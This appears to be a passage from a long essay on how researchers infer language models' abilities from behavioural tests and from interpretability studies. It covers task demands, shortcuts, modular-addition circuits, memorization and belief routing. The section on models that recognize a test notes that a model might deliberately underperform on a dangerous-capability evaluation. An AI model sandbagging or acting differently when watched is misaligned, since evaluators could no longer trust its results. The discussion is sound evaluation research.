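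Hu and Frank measured four abilities with a more demanding method and a less demanding one.

| Ability | More demanding | Less demanding |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy (digit matrices) | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of the listed answers |
| Resisting a tempting answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and the tempting answer |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Answer a question about which word comes next | Read off the word's probability as a continuation |
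| Grammar | Say which of two sentences is more grammatical | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

In March 2024, Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. None had been through the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The less demanding methods generally produced better scores, and the gap between methods tended to be smaller in larger models. The main exception was the Pythia family, in which the gap hardly changed with size. They also tested copies of one model, OLMo 7B, saved at ten points in its training. The less demanding methods detected its abilities with analogies and word prediction earlier in training.

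Hu and Frank interpret their results as evidence that small models have abilities that the demands of the test keep them from showing. For the first two abilities, however, the same pattern could arise without any hidden ability. They measured the gap by comparing the odds of a right answer under each method. A model that lacks the ability and picks at random between two listed answers has odds of 1 to 1. When it has to write the answer itself, it may be right only 1% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 99. Its odds are then 99 times better with the easier method. A capable model that scores 90% when choosing and 80% when writing has odds of 9 to 1 and 4 to 1, which differ by a factor of only 2.25. The gap is therefore much larger for the model that lacks the ability.

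Something like this seems to have happened in a test that included bat-and-ball-type questions. The larger models strongly preferred the tempting wrong answer. The small models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one, but they preferred odd answers to both. If we compared only the right and tempting answers, we would count the small models' result as a success.

The grammar results are better evidence, because guessing gives 50% with either method. When the researchers asked Pythia and OLMo models which of two sentences was more grammatical, the models did not do appreciably better than chance. They scored higher when the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences themselves, so having to answer a question about grammar probably lowered their scores. The higher scores still don't show how the models separated good sentences from bad ones. One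 pair in the test was "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". A model could choose correctly because "that chair" is a more common pair of words than "that chairs", without using any rule about singular and plural. Removing a demand can reveal an ability that the first test missed, but the second test needs conflict items as much as the first did.

Current commercial models are far larger than these and have been trained extensively to answer questions, so they should have little trouble when asked to choose between sentence 1 and sentence 2. Hu and Frank's warning applies mainly to the small open models that many psychologists still use.

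### People practice and models start cold

Comparisons between people and models are unfair if only one group learns what the task is. In 2022, Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported that people did better than language models at making verbs agree with distant subjects in nested sentences. In the sentence about the boy, the cats and the dog, "barks" must agree with "dog", although "cats" is closer.

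Millière and Rathkopf describe how Andrew Lampinen reexamined this result in 2023. The people in the original study had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models saw each sentence without explanation. Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt to give the models a comparable introduction. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.

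The examples in the prompt could have taught the models the task rather than just explaining it, but the people had training too. The models also succeeded at greater depths of nesting, so it is unlikely that they had just learned to copy the pattern of the examples. The original comparison is therefore poor evidence that people handle nesting better than models do.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) lists attention checks among the advantages that people often have in these comparisons. In the false-belief study with 192 passages, people scored well above GPT-3 with attention checks and slightly below it without them. No one excluded GPT-3's answers on passages where it had lost track of the object.

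### How much processing a model gets

Millière and Rathkopf call it "auxiliary oversight" to treat every failure as a lack of competence. Besides task demands, they describe two factors that can make a competent model fail, one of which is interference between procedures inside the model. For example, a small network that had learned a general method for a kind of addition still made errors because answers it had memorized earlier interfered.

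The other is how much processing a model may do before it answers. A person who can't do a long multiplication in their head may do it easily with pencil and paper, and models do better on many problems when they can write out intermediate steps. Writing might help for some reason other than the extra processing, but Millière and Rathkopf also describe an experimental model, Huginn-0125, that can repeat its internal processing without writing anything. It had to complete a sentence by naming what was too big when someone put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars. After a few rounds of processing it preferred "jars", but after more rounds it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks".

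The model and the question were the same for both answers, so the extra rounds could not have given the model new information. We can reasonably say that it already had what it needed. But "ideal conditions" must include a limit on processing. Otherwise competence is too easy to claim, since a patient person with enough paper could carry out almost any calculation by following instructions. Saying what a model can do with a given amount of processing is more useful than saying what it can do in principle.

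In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin propose that a model can do a task if it would reliably succeed were it to try. Under this definition, a capable model may still fail because it did not attempt the task, for instance because it misread the question. The definition also excludes lucky successes, because they are not reliable. Applying it still requires deciding what counts as trying for a program, and in which circumstances the program must succeed reliably.

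### Unhuman methods and collections of shortcuts

A model may succeed by a method that no person would use. Millière and Rathkopf call the assumption that such a method cannot be general "mechanistic chauvinism." They argue that a network is competent at addition if its algorithm works on all the sums in question, however unfamiliar the algorithm is. In their view, a giant table of memorized sums would not be enough, because it could not handle new ones. Rathkopf and Millière make the same case in the version published in *Computational Linguistics* in June 2026.

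Their standard works well for the two extremes, a table and an algorithm, but a large collection of shortcuts lies somewhere between them. Each shortcut covers some cases, and together they may cover nearly everything on a test. One view is that such a collection is still not the competence at issue. On this view, a model that can reason about beliefs uses information about who saw what, and a thousand rules about "watches", "thinks" and transparent bags don't do that.

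Yetman illustrates one reason the difference matters with a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder from many starting points. If the squirrel represents where the feeder is, one explanation covers all its routes; otherwise, each set of conditions needs its own. Yetman also requires robust behavior to survive small changes in conditions, including changes that never actually happen. A collection of shortcuts could fail this requirement and still pass every item on a test, because no item happened to fall outside the cases the shortcuts cover.

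Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, point out that people also rely on memory in tasks meant to measure reasoning, and they ask critics to judge people and models by the same standard. That is fair, but it does not make the two cases equal. Someone who knows the multiplication tables by heart can usually work out 7 × 8 by adding if their memory fails. The corresponding evidence that a model has a second method would be continued success on items where the known shortcuts give the wrong answer.

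Competence in this sense is a matter of degree. Researchers who have looked inside models have found shortcuts and general procedures side by side, so a yes or no may describe a model badly. The range of cases in which its answers stay right is more informative.

### A thousand people in a line

Jiang and Zhai tried to measure such a range. A program described a line of 4 to 1,024 people, one pair of neighbors per sentence ("Amy is in front of Bob"), with the sentences in random order. The model had to determine whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. A second version of each problem reworded some of the sentences ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffled them again, without changing the right answer.

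They count a model as competent only if it gets both wordings right at every size, which is a stricter test than average accuracy. With 1,024 names, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, answered 77.5% of the problems correctly in the original wording. Among the pairs where both replies were a valid yes or no, it got both wordings right in 56.8%, exactly one right in 32.7%, and neither right in 10.5%. With four names, it got both right in 97%.

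GPT-4.1's average accuracy over the two wordings was 73.1% at the largest size. If its answers to the two wordings were unrelated, each with a 73.1% chance of being right, both would be right 53% of the time. The actual figure is only slightly higher, so knowing that GPT-4.1 had solved a problem in one wording did little to help predict whether it would solve it in the other.

An unreliable model might give different answers even to the same text, so Jiang and Zhai also tested the changes separately. Shuffling the sentences changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 percentage points. Turning all the sentences around lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by another 9.1 points. Replacing "front" and "behind" with "left" and "right" had a larger effect, lowering GPT-4.1's accuracy across all sizes from 93.1% to 70.9%. The model answered "yes" to 78% of the left-right questions in the original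 wording, although "yes" was correct for only half. A procedure that worked out the order and ignored the wording would not do this.

GPT-5.4, a later model that can reason before it answers, did much better. The table shows its scores for different amounts of reasoning. "Same answer" is the share of pairs in which its two answers agreed, whether or not they were right.

| Names and reasoning effort | Original wording | Second wording | Same answer |
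|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1,024, none | 77.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| 4 to 1,024, low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.0% |
| 4 to 1,024, medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| 4 to 1,024, high | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| 2,048, none | 67.0% | 67.5% | 60.5% |
| 2,048, low | 64.5% | 53.0% | 82.5% |
| 2,048, medium | 85.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |
| 2,048, high | 94.0% | 65.0% | 67.0% |

With up to 1,024 names, most failures without reasoning were evidently due to too little processing. With 2,048 names, a 29-point gap between the wordings remained even at high effort. Jiang and Zhai also changed how they presented the largest problems, so the extra length may not be the only cause. The model had room to finish its reasoning in all these cases.

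Calling these failures a lack of competence departs from Chomsky's use of the word. Jiang and Zhai did not test people, but a person who had to read 2,047 sentences about who stands in front of whom would surely make mistakes, and someone who read only a hundred might too. Chomsky distinguished competence from performance so that such errors would not count against what a speaker knows. Jiang and Zhai's condition is a good measure of how far a model's answers can be trusted, but a model can have a fully general procedure and still violate the condition by sometimes carrying out the procedure badly.

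Success on the test has the opposite problem, because the questions allow a shortcut, as Jiang and Zhai acknowledge. Every question is about the two ends of the line, and the description mentions each end only once. If Amy is at one end and the only sentence about her is "Amy is in front of Bob", she must be in front of everyone. A correct answer about 1,024 people may therefore require only finding one sentence, not following a chain of 1,023 comparisons. Asking about two people in the middle would block this shortcut, because each has one neighbor in front and one behind, so no single sentence gives the answer unless the two stand next to each other.

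### When an excuse can be tested

If any failure can be dismissed as a performance error, no failure counts against competence. A defender of Nim could always have asked for another test with fewer auxiliary demands. To prevent this, anyone who blames an auxiliary demand should name it before the next experiment, measure it separately, predict how much the score will recover without it, and then remove it.

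Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, describe a case that comes close to meeting these conditions. Language models often made mistakes with large numbers, which looked like an inability to add. The suspected demand was the way the tokenizer splits numbers. If it splits them into groups of three digits from the left, 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, while 89012 becomes 890 and 12, and the groups don't line up for addition. Splitting from the right gives 1, 234 and 567, and 89 and 012, which do line up. Splitting numbers from the right greatly improved the models' arithmetic.

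The changed test can distinguish this explanation from a real inability to add. The original test cannot, because both predict failure on it. Suppose a model gets 20% of the sums right. If it cannot add, it should still get about 20% right after the change, but if the grouping was to blame, it might get 90%. Each correct answer on the changed test then favors the grouping explanation by 4.5 to 1 (90/20), and each wrong answer favors inability by 8 to 1 (80/10). Without a prediction of how much the score should recover, even a rise from 20% to 25% could be taken as support for the grouping explanation.

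| Failure | Suspected demand | How researchers removed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babies drop toys | Control of the hands | Measured how long they looked | They seemed to expect objects to fall |
| A chimpanzee does not speak | Vocal tract | Taught sign language | Words, but no grammar |
| Models get verbs wrong in nested sentences | No introduction to the task | Added examples | As good as people or better |
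| Models get large sums wrong | Grouping of digits | Grouped digits from the right | Much better |

Measuring a task demand separately guards against blaming a failure on something the model can do. If someone says that a model fails false-belief stories because it forgets where the object is, the model should also get questions about the object's location wrong. If it answers those correctly and still gets the belief wrong, forgetting does not explain the failure.

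A change that removes a demand from a test must not also do the task being tested. A calculator removes the difficulty of large numbers from an arithmetic test, but it also does the arithmetic. The code that helped GPT-4 with letter-string puzzles is a borderline case because it did more than count.

It must also be clear that a demand is separate from the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf consider a demand auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of what the test is about. A model's ability to say which sentence is grammatical is independent of whether it tracks grammar. It is less clear that working out what someone can see through a transparent bag is independent of theory of mind. A model that fails to work this out may lack only a fact about transparent bags, but knowing what others can see is a large part of knowing what they believe.

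Success after one change of method is rarely enough to establish an ability. Early studies concluded that dogs could not track a hidden object, but the dogs were watching the container that had carried it. Voudouris and colleagues report that researchers now credit dogs with the ability because several independent tasks support that conclusion. Claims about models need the same variety of tests, since a model may pass any single new test by using a shortcut.

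### Models that recognize a test

A model may also perform differently because it recognizes that someone is testing it. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, which found that the leading models of the time could distinguish tests from ordinary use better than chance, though not as well as people.

Recognizing a test can lower a model's score as well as raise it. Claude called the story about a flower on a chest "a classic false belief task" and then gave the classic answer, which was wrong according to the answer key. Recognizing a familiar puzzle is different from realizing that nobody will rely on the answer, but either can make a model behave differently on a test than in ordinary use. In a test for a dangerous ability, a model might do badly on purpose. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, such a failure would not show that the ability was missing, because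 the model had not tried.

People in experiments usually all know that they are in one. They may try to please the experimenter or look good, but the effect is much the same in every condition. A model has only its input to go on, so one version of an item may look more like a test than another. Language models have also been trained on more published psychology tests than most people have read. The standard Sally-Anne story is easy to recognize as a test, while a request for help with a message to an absent colleague is not, even if both depend on the same false belief. A difference in scores between the two might then come from recognizing the test rather than from how well the model tracks beliefs.

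The conditions for testing an excuse apply here too. Researchers can show the model each item and ask whether it comes from a test, then rewrite the items to resemble real requests and predict how the scores will change. Asking is the weak step, because the question itself may suggest that an item is from a test, and a model that performs badly on purpose might also deny having noticed a test. Millière and Rathkopf consider looking inside a model the most direct way to find out whether an auxiliary factor caused a failure, and the model's own answers may be especially unhelpful in this case.

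## Checks against models whose internal workings have been examined

Researchers can read a network's activations, the numbers it computes while answering a question, and work out what information they carry. They can also change some of those numbers and see whether the answer changes as their account of the mechanism predicts. Where they have done both, we can compare the mechanism inferred from the answers with what the network was doing.

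### Sums on a clock

The clearest case is modular addition, which adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, as a clock does with hours. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on such sums, with 113 as the divisor. The network received examples but no rules, and it soon answered all its training sums correctly but still did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

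These scores suggest that the network first memorized the sums and later found a general procedure. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by examining the network, and worked out the procedure. The network represents the numbers from 0 to 112 as points spaced evenly around a circle, about 3.19 degrees apart. To add 55 and 71, it adds their angles, 175.2 and 226.2 degrees, to get 401.4 degrees. A full turn is 360 degrees, so this is the same position as 41.4 degrees, which represents 13. This is the correct answer because 55 + 71 = 126, and 126 − 113 = 13.

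The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of its angle from that position. The right answer, 13, scores 1, but 12 and 14 both score 0.998, so a small error could make either of them win. The network avoids this by repeating the sum on five circles that space the numbers differently. For example, on a circle where each number is 40 places further round than the one before, 12 is 127 degrees from 13 and scores only −0.61. The number 78 is next to 13 on that circle, but it scored −0.89 on the first. Only 13 gets the top score on both.

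The scores were misleading about when the change happened. Nanda and colleagues switched off either the circle procedure or everything else at various points in training, and found that the procedure had formed before accuracy on new sums reached its peak. The final improvement came while a training penalty on large weights was removing the memorized answers. Millière and Rathkopf warn about this kind of interference from memorized answers.

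### Two procedures with the same score

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks on sums with 59 as the fixed number. Some learned the procedure just described, which the paper calls the Clock. Others learned the Pizza, which finds the point halfway between the two numbers instead of adding their angles.

On a clock face, for example, 1 + 3 and 7 + 9 both come to 4 o'clock. The point halfway between 1 and 3 lies toward 2, and the point halfway between 7 and 9 lies toward 8, directly opposite. One line through the center contains both points, along with the halfway points of other pairs that add up to 4. To find the sum, the network only has to work out which line the halfway point is on. The method fails for opposite numbers such as 5 and 11, because their halfway point is the center, where all the lines cross. Pizza networks compensate by using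 several circles. When Zhong and colleagues left one such network with a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4% accurate, while a Clock network with three circles got every answer right.

Intact networks of both kinds answered 100% of new sums correctly, so counting right answers could not distinguish them. But in a Pizza network, the raw score for the right answer falls as the two numbers get closer to being opposite each other, which does not happen in a Clock network. A researcher could have detected this difference without looking inside the networks, but only by recording the scores and knowing which pattern to look for.

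The networks learned from the same sums, but the procedure each one learned depended on details of its design, such as its width and how much it could use attention, the operation that moves information between tokens. Only about a third of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles. As with the hundred copies of BERT, networks with equal scores used different procedures.

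McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. They argue that both narrow down the answer by combining several partial clues, much as the Chinese remainder theorem does. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. In the networks the clues are less exact, because each neuron responds to a group of numbers close together on one of the circles. Only the right answer belongs to all the groups.

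Whether two networks use the same mechanism therefore depends on how much detail the description includes. A researcher can ignore the difference between the Clock and the Pizza when checking whether a network memorized its answers, because both are general algorithms, but needs to know the difference to predict which sums will go wrong when the network is damaged.

### Arithmetic by partial rules

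Researchers have found less tidy mechanisms in language models, which learn arithmetic along with everything else in their training data. In 2025 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported that language models solve arithmetic problems with a "bag of heuristics", many partial rules stored in the activations of individual neurons. Beckmann and Queloz describe a related study of how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One part of the model estimates that the sum is around 92, another computes that it ends in 95, and a third computes that it ends in 5. A sum of two two-digit numbers that ends in 95 must be either 95 or 195, and the estimate rules out 195.

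On a test with new two-digit sums, this model would appear to have a general procedure for addition. In one sense it does, because its parts together cover all such sums. But no part adds the numbers the way a schoolchild does, and how far the method generalizes depends on how far each part does. The parts are still less shallow than a rule like "name the first place mentioned". Working out the last digit of the sum from the last digits of the two numbers uses the structure of addition, and is also the first step in the method children learn.

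### Wrong answers built on right ones

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found a network that both memorized an answer and worked one out for the same question. They trained a small network on 40,000 four-digit sums and gave 5% of them a random wrong answer. In one example, 3012 + 2473 was given as 7143 instead of 5485. Each wrong answer differed from the right one in every digit, so the network could not produce it by adding correctly.

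About 4,000 steps into training, the network gave the right answer to nearly all the sums whose training labels were wrong, although it had never seen those right answers. After about 5,000 steps, it started to switch to the wrong answers. It eventually reproduced them almost perfectly and still got nearly all new sums right.

Du and colleagues then examined how the fully trained network arrived at the first digit of a memorized answer. They read off the digit the network would have given if it had stopped at an earlier layer. At one middle layer, this was the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorized one about 10% of the time. By the last layer, it was the memorized digit almost every time, so the network was still adding and replaced the result in later layers.

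In a second task, the network seems to have needed the reasoning to retrieve memorized wrong answers. It answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Adam's mentor is Drew and Drew's crush is Helen, so the right answer is Helen. When Du and colleagues removed the information about the mentor from the activations, the network became much worse at giving memorized wrong names, even though recalling a memorized name doesn't require working out who the mentor is. The drop was smaller than on questions the network answered by reasoning.

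A wrong answer such as 7143 is strong behavioral evidence of memorization, but it does not rule out that the network was adding. Memorization and reasoning are not always alternatives, because a network can use a general procedure as the first stage of recalling an answer. The researchers trained very small networks from scratch, so large language models may store memories differently. Still, the result matters for contamination studies, because evidence that a model memorized a test item does not show that the model lacks a general way to solve it.

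### Belief and reality

GPT-4's mixed results on false-belief stories left it unclear whether a model keeps a character's belief separate from the facts or has only learned how such stories usually go. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) looked for this separation inside open models from three families, with 7 or 14 billion parameters. In a typical item, Anna believes a cup is blue, but it is actually red. The model then completes either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is".

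Steele and colleagues found two mechanisms. The first, which they call a slot, holds a color. When they copied the contents of the slot from an item about a red cup into one about a blue cup, the model's answer changed to red. This worked about equally well for questions about beliefs and questions about facts, so the slot does not determine whether the model reports a belief or a fact.

The second mechanism, a router, does that at the end of the question. To test it, the researchers copied the router's activations from a story about another object in a third color. If those activations had carried a color, the model would have named the third one, but it never did. Instead, it switched to the other color in its own story, from the real color to the believed one or the reverse. Belief and reality also had separate routers. In OLMo 2, removing the belief router lowered accuracy on belief questions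 from 95.6% to 0%, and removing the reality router lowered accuracy on questions about facts from 100% to 2.2%. Removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference.

Reading the activations without changing them could have misled the researchers about where the answer was controlled. In one model, a simple classifier could tell from the activations at the color word whether the sentence was about a belief or a fact, with 100% accuracy in nearly every layer. But the slot that controlled the answer did not use that information.

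These findings partly agree with the more favorable reading of the behavior. On these items, the models were not just repeating the last color mentioned or assuming that characters are always wrong. But the items are much simpler than the disputed stories. When the text says what Anna believes, the model only has to find the right sentence. In other items, Carol sees only one of two characters paint an object, and the model has to infer her belief. Changing which painter Carol saw changed the answer about 99% of the time. But the text states whom Carol saw, so a rule that looks for the name after "sees" would work equally well. Steele and colleagues did not locate the part of the network that makes this inference.

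In the stories about transparent containers, earlier models seemed to have trouble working out what a character could see. This difficulty may also explain why the same kind of model can have a belief router and still fail ordinary false-belief stories. In Kouwenhoven and colleagues' tests, for example, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 nearly always failed false-belief stories that ended with "goes to get". The router is evidence that a model can report a character's belief separately from the facts once it has identified that belief, but not that it can reliably identify it.

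### Grammar and reasoning

Mahowald and colleagues judged language models much better at formal than at functional competence. They proposed that models might do better if separate mechanisms handled grammar and reasoning, as they seem to in the brain. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) checked whether training had already produced this separation in five open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

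For each task, the researchers looked for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that can do the task nearly as well as the whole. They accepted a circuit once it preserved at least 85% of the model's performance. In one formal task, the model had to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are". The researchers ran the model on this phrase but replaced the activations outside the proposed circuit with those from "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". If the model still preferred "are", the circuit contained what the task required. The functional tasks included naming capital cities and keeping track of which object was in which box.

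Hanna and colleagues then compared pairs of circuits in two ways. They measured what share of the connections found in either circuit appeared in both, and how much of the model's performance on one task the other task's circuit could recover. The table gives the median for each kind of pair.

| Circuits compared | Shared connections | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 15% | 11% |
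| Two functional tasks | 11% | 14% |
| One of each | 11% | 1% or 5%, depending on direction |

The first measure gives little support for a single language network. Two grammar tasks shared hardly more connections than a grammar task and a reasoning task did. The two kinds of task do differ on the second measure, and when the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all the formal tasks fell into one group. But a circuit for one formal task typically recovered only about a tenth of the performance on another.

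The conclusion drawn from behavior was therefore partly right but too simple. These models contain many specialized circuits, and those for grammar are somewhat more alike in what they can do. The separation also appeared on tasks that the models mostly did well, so it did not just reflect good grammar and bad reasoning, and equal scores would not have revealed it.

Arithmetic is another ability that may not be one thing. In *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025) trained a classifier to distinguish activations for plain equations from activations for ordinary language. It was right 100% of the time at every layer after the initial token lookup, and it classified all the word problems that require arithmetic as language. A model may therefore handle "1 + 2" differently from a story about someone who gets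 two more books. This is weaker evidence than a circuit, because Kisako and colleagues only read the activations. Their classifiers also perfectly separated general text from questions with numerical answers, so perfect separation does not require two different abilities.

### Rules over symbols

The letter-string dispute was about whether GPT-3 had learned to reason by analogy or had only learned familiar sequences. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examined how the 70-billion-parameter open model Llama 3 infers abstract rules. Taylor Webb, who led the original GPT-3 study, also worked on this one.

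They describe three stages, each carried out by attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Suppose the prompt contains "cup tree cup" and "dog pen dog", followed by "sun leaf". In the early layers, some heads replace each word with an abstract variable according to how it relates to the others, so that both examples become A B A. In the middle layers, other heads use this pattern to predict that the next variable is A. In the later layers, a third set of heads finds the word that A stands for in the current sequence, which is "sun". The procedure works for any words, including ones that have never appeared together.

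*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports heads of the first kind in another model. Its authors copied activations between prompts that followed different rules and found three heads in the first layer that had the expected effect on the answer.

This supports Webb's side on the general question, because a model that only matched familiar sequences would not need variables. It is less helpful for the puzzles the two sides disagreed about most, which require finding the next letter in a shuffled alphabet. A mechanism for repetition patterns fits GPT-3's success at removing repeated letters but does not explain why it failed on the next-letter puzzles, and nobody can now examine that model to find out.

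### Many mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz argue that findings like these follow from how language models learn. Training puts little limit on how many mechanisms a model can develop for a task, and the model doesn't have to discard a crude mechanism when it acquires a better one. The mechanisms then run in parallel and their outputs combine. When Claude 3.5 is given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" and makes all sports more likely, while another responds to the name and makes basketball more likely.

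Othello-GPT, the network trained on lists of Othello moves, has both a record of the board and a collection of partial rules. A classifier could read the state of each square from the network's activations, with error rates as low as 1.7%. When the researchers changed a disc's color in the activations, the network chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. Later work also found narrow rules, such as one that updates certain squares only when A4 is played and particular neighboring squares are occupied. Near the end of a game, the network seemed to rely less on its record of the board, perhaps because simpler rules were enough.

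A general mechanism can also be present without determining the model's answer. Researchers have found a circuit that processes the logical form of syllogisms, but other mechanisms that respond to the plausibility of the content can overwhelm it. A model is less likely to accept a valid argument with the premises "all apples are vegetations" and "all vegetations are institutions" than one that says apples are edible fruits.

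Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success cannot show whether a model relies on general mechanisms or on "a swarm of shallow heuristics". This is true of any number of items on which both give the same answer, but it would be too strong as a claim about all behavioral tests. The argument about apples and institutions, for example, is a conflict item because logic and plausibility favor different answers, and the model's behavior shows the effect of plausibility.

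Their argument does change what a conflict item can establish. Multiplying likelihood ratios over several items assumes that a single mechanism produces all of a model's answers. If several mechanisms run in parallel, a correct answer shows only that the general mechanism determined the answer on that item, and a wrong answer does not show that the model lacks it. A model that scores 70% on conflict items might have a general mechanism that usually determines its answers. In that case, it is more useful to find out on which items another mechanism does so than to ask which mechanism the model has.

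### More than one explanation inside

Looking inside a network does not always lead to a single explanation of its behavior. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, applies the statistical concept of identifiability to these explanations, which must specify an algorithm and where in the network it runs. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets researchers' criteria for accepting an explanation. Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could list and test every candidate. They found that several different circuits could reproduce the same behavior, and that several interpretations could fit a single circuit.

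This is a version of Anderson's mimicry problem inside the network. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines the problem in language models from three families. Earlier work had found small groups of neurons that carry the intermediate steps when a model goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. The paper tests every subset of such a group to see how much of the group is necessary and whether separate parts would each be sufficient alone.

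Experiments that change activations make it harder for a rival explanation to fit the results, since it has to predict the effects of each change as well as the original answers. But with enough freedom to choose which activations to change, researchers can find some that control the answer even though the network does not normally use them. Steele and colleagues guarded against this by removing their routers from otherwise unchanged runs. The answers collapsed, so the models had been using the routers.

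When several explanations fit the evidence, how much that matters depends on what they disagree about. If two candidate circuits both add numbers by a general method, researchers can reject the claim that the network memorized its answers without knowing which circuit is right. But if one circuit would work for every sum and the other only for sums like those already tested, they still need to find a new sum on which the two give different answers.
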